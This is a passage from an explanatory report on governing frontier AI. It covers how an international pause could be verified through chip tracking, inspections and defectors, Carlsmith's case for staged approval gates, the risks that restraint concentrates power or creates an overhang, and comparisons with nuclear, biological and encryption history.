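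Much of the equipment does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around it until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, but they can take years to expose a secret programme. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and 17 years passed before the first defector reached the West. An AI project might need far fewer staff. But few researchers can advance the most powerful AI, so Barnett thinks rivals might notice if several disappeared into a secret laboratory.

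None of these methods can find a small, hidden cluster of chips with confidence, and RAND's paper deals only with projects that use thousands of chips for months. Detecting projects of that size would be enough to check compliance with a limit on today's largest training runs, but it would become less useful as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model fell.

Both governments would still have to let inspectors in. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Those inspectors counted missiles and bombers. The nearest equivalent in AI is chips, because software is much easier to copy or hide.

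### Stopping, and approving the next step

Carlsmith distinguishes between "red-lighting", or halting further progress, and "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe enough. Red-lighting is simpler, but a system that can only block progress gives developers little reason to support it and includes no plan for when it breaks down. He would prefer something like a series of gates, with a new decision at each level of capability.

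The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers show it their designs because they trust it not to pass them to competitors. An AI regulator could work the same way within one country, but rival countries have no such neutral body. International inspectors might need to know how an American model worked to judge whether it was safe, and the United States would assume that anything a Chinese inspector learned would reach the Chinese government. Any secret Chinese project would then benefit from American discoveries, which would shorten how long the pause could safely last.

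The countries could share their methods openly, which would erase the leader's advantage, or forbid all further progress, which would leave no way to end the pause. Carlsmith hopes that better tools for checking a model without revealing its secrets might solve the problem, but he considers it a serious barrier. The Baruch Plan faced a similar problem in 1946, when neither side would make itself vulnerable first.

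Like Bostrom and Binder, he thinks waiting has its own dangers, so he objects to demanding near-certainty before approving a step. By his figures, a pause is worth continuing as long as safety research lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks research could easily achieve that for several years, but perhaps not for decades.

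### How restraint could make things worse

Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. If there is no neutral body to approve new AI, governments may be tempted to merge all advanced work into one project, or to let one country enforce the rules with overwhelming military force. Whoever controlled that project would have the most powerful technology in the world and no competitors. An unrestrained race could produce the same result if one company or country won it, so the danger is a reason to oppose particular kinds of restraint more than to oppose slowing down in general.

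Restraint could also help authoritarian states. If democracies regulate their own companies and China does not, or if a shared pause gives China time to catch up, a dictatorship might end up with the strongest AI. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this risk. The risk matters less if nobody could control the strongest AI.

A third danger, which Bostrom also warned about, is a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause. Carlsmith calls the unused progress that causes this jump an *overhang*. Limiting chip production during the pause would make the jump smaller, but it would also make the pause more expensive.

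Competition may be less of an obstacle to restraint than it looks, because rivals share the danger. Carlsmith agrees with Grace that if rushing is dangerous enough, a country can do best by holding back when its rival does. He adds that saying the other side will never cooperate helps make that true.

This works only if both governments accept that the danger is real. A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax will rush ahead no matter what the other side does, and will see no point in an agreement.

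### Which cases are closest to AI

Scholars most often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. They generally agree that both technologies could do good or enormous harm and that governments see both as vital to their power. They also agree that AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons because it is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies dominate it, and nothing like Hiroshima has persuaded everyone of the danger. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful for showing what would fail and for reminding people that governments once seriously discussed putting a whole technology under international control.

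Different parts of AI development resemble different cases. Large-scale training is most like making nuclear weapons, because it needs scarce equipment in big, visible plants and only a few organisations can do it. Research on better methods is more like work on biological weapons, because outsiders would struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work. A finished model that anyone can download is like the encryption software of the 1990s. Commercially, AI is closest to nuclear power, which also had customers and powerful companies behind it. But countries that gave up reactors did not expect rivals to conquer them as a result.

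Recombinant DNA and mirror life are less similar to AI. In both cases, a small group of scientists could speak for nearly everyone able to do the work, and no company had a product to lose. AI may have been in that position around 2010, but it no longer is.

People who agree on this history can therefore still disagree about AI. Those who think dangerous AI will always need huge data centres expect nuclear-style inspections to work, while those who think a few hundred chips will be enough within five years expect undetectable cheating, as in the Soviet biological programme. The evidence does not settle this, because estimates of how quickly AI methods improve differ by a factor of 20.

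They also disagree about how much time is needed. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because they think developers are nowhere near solving alignment. Carlsmith thinks a few years would be the most valuable part of any pause, and that AI systems could do much of the safety research during it. Scher and colleagues would therefore probably consider a treaty that held for four years a failure, even though it would be a success by Carlsmith's standard.
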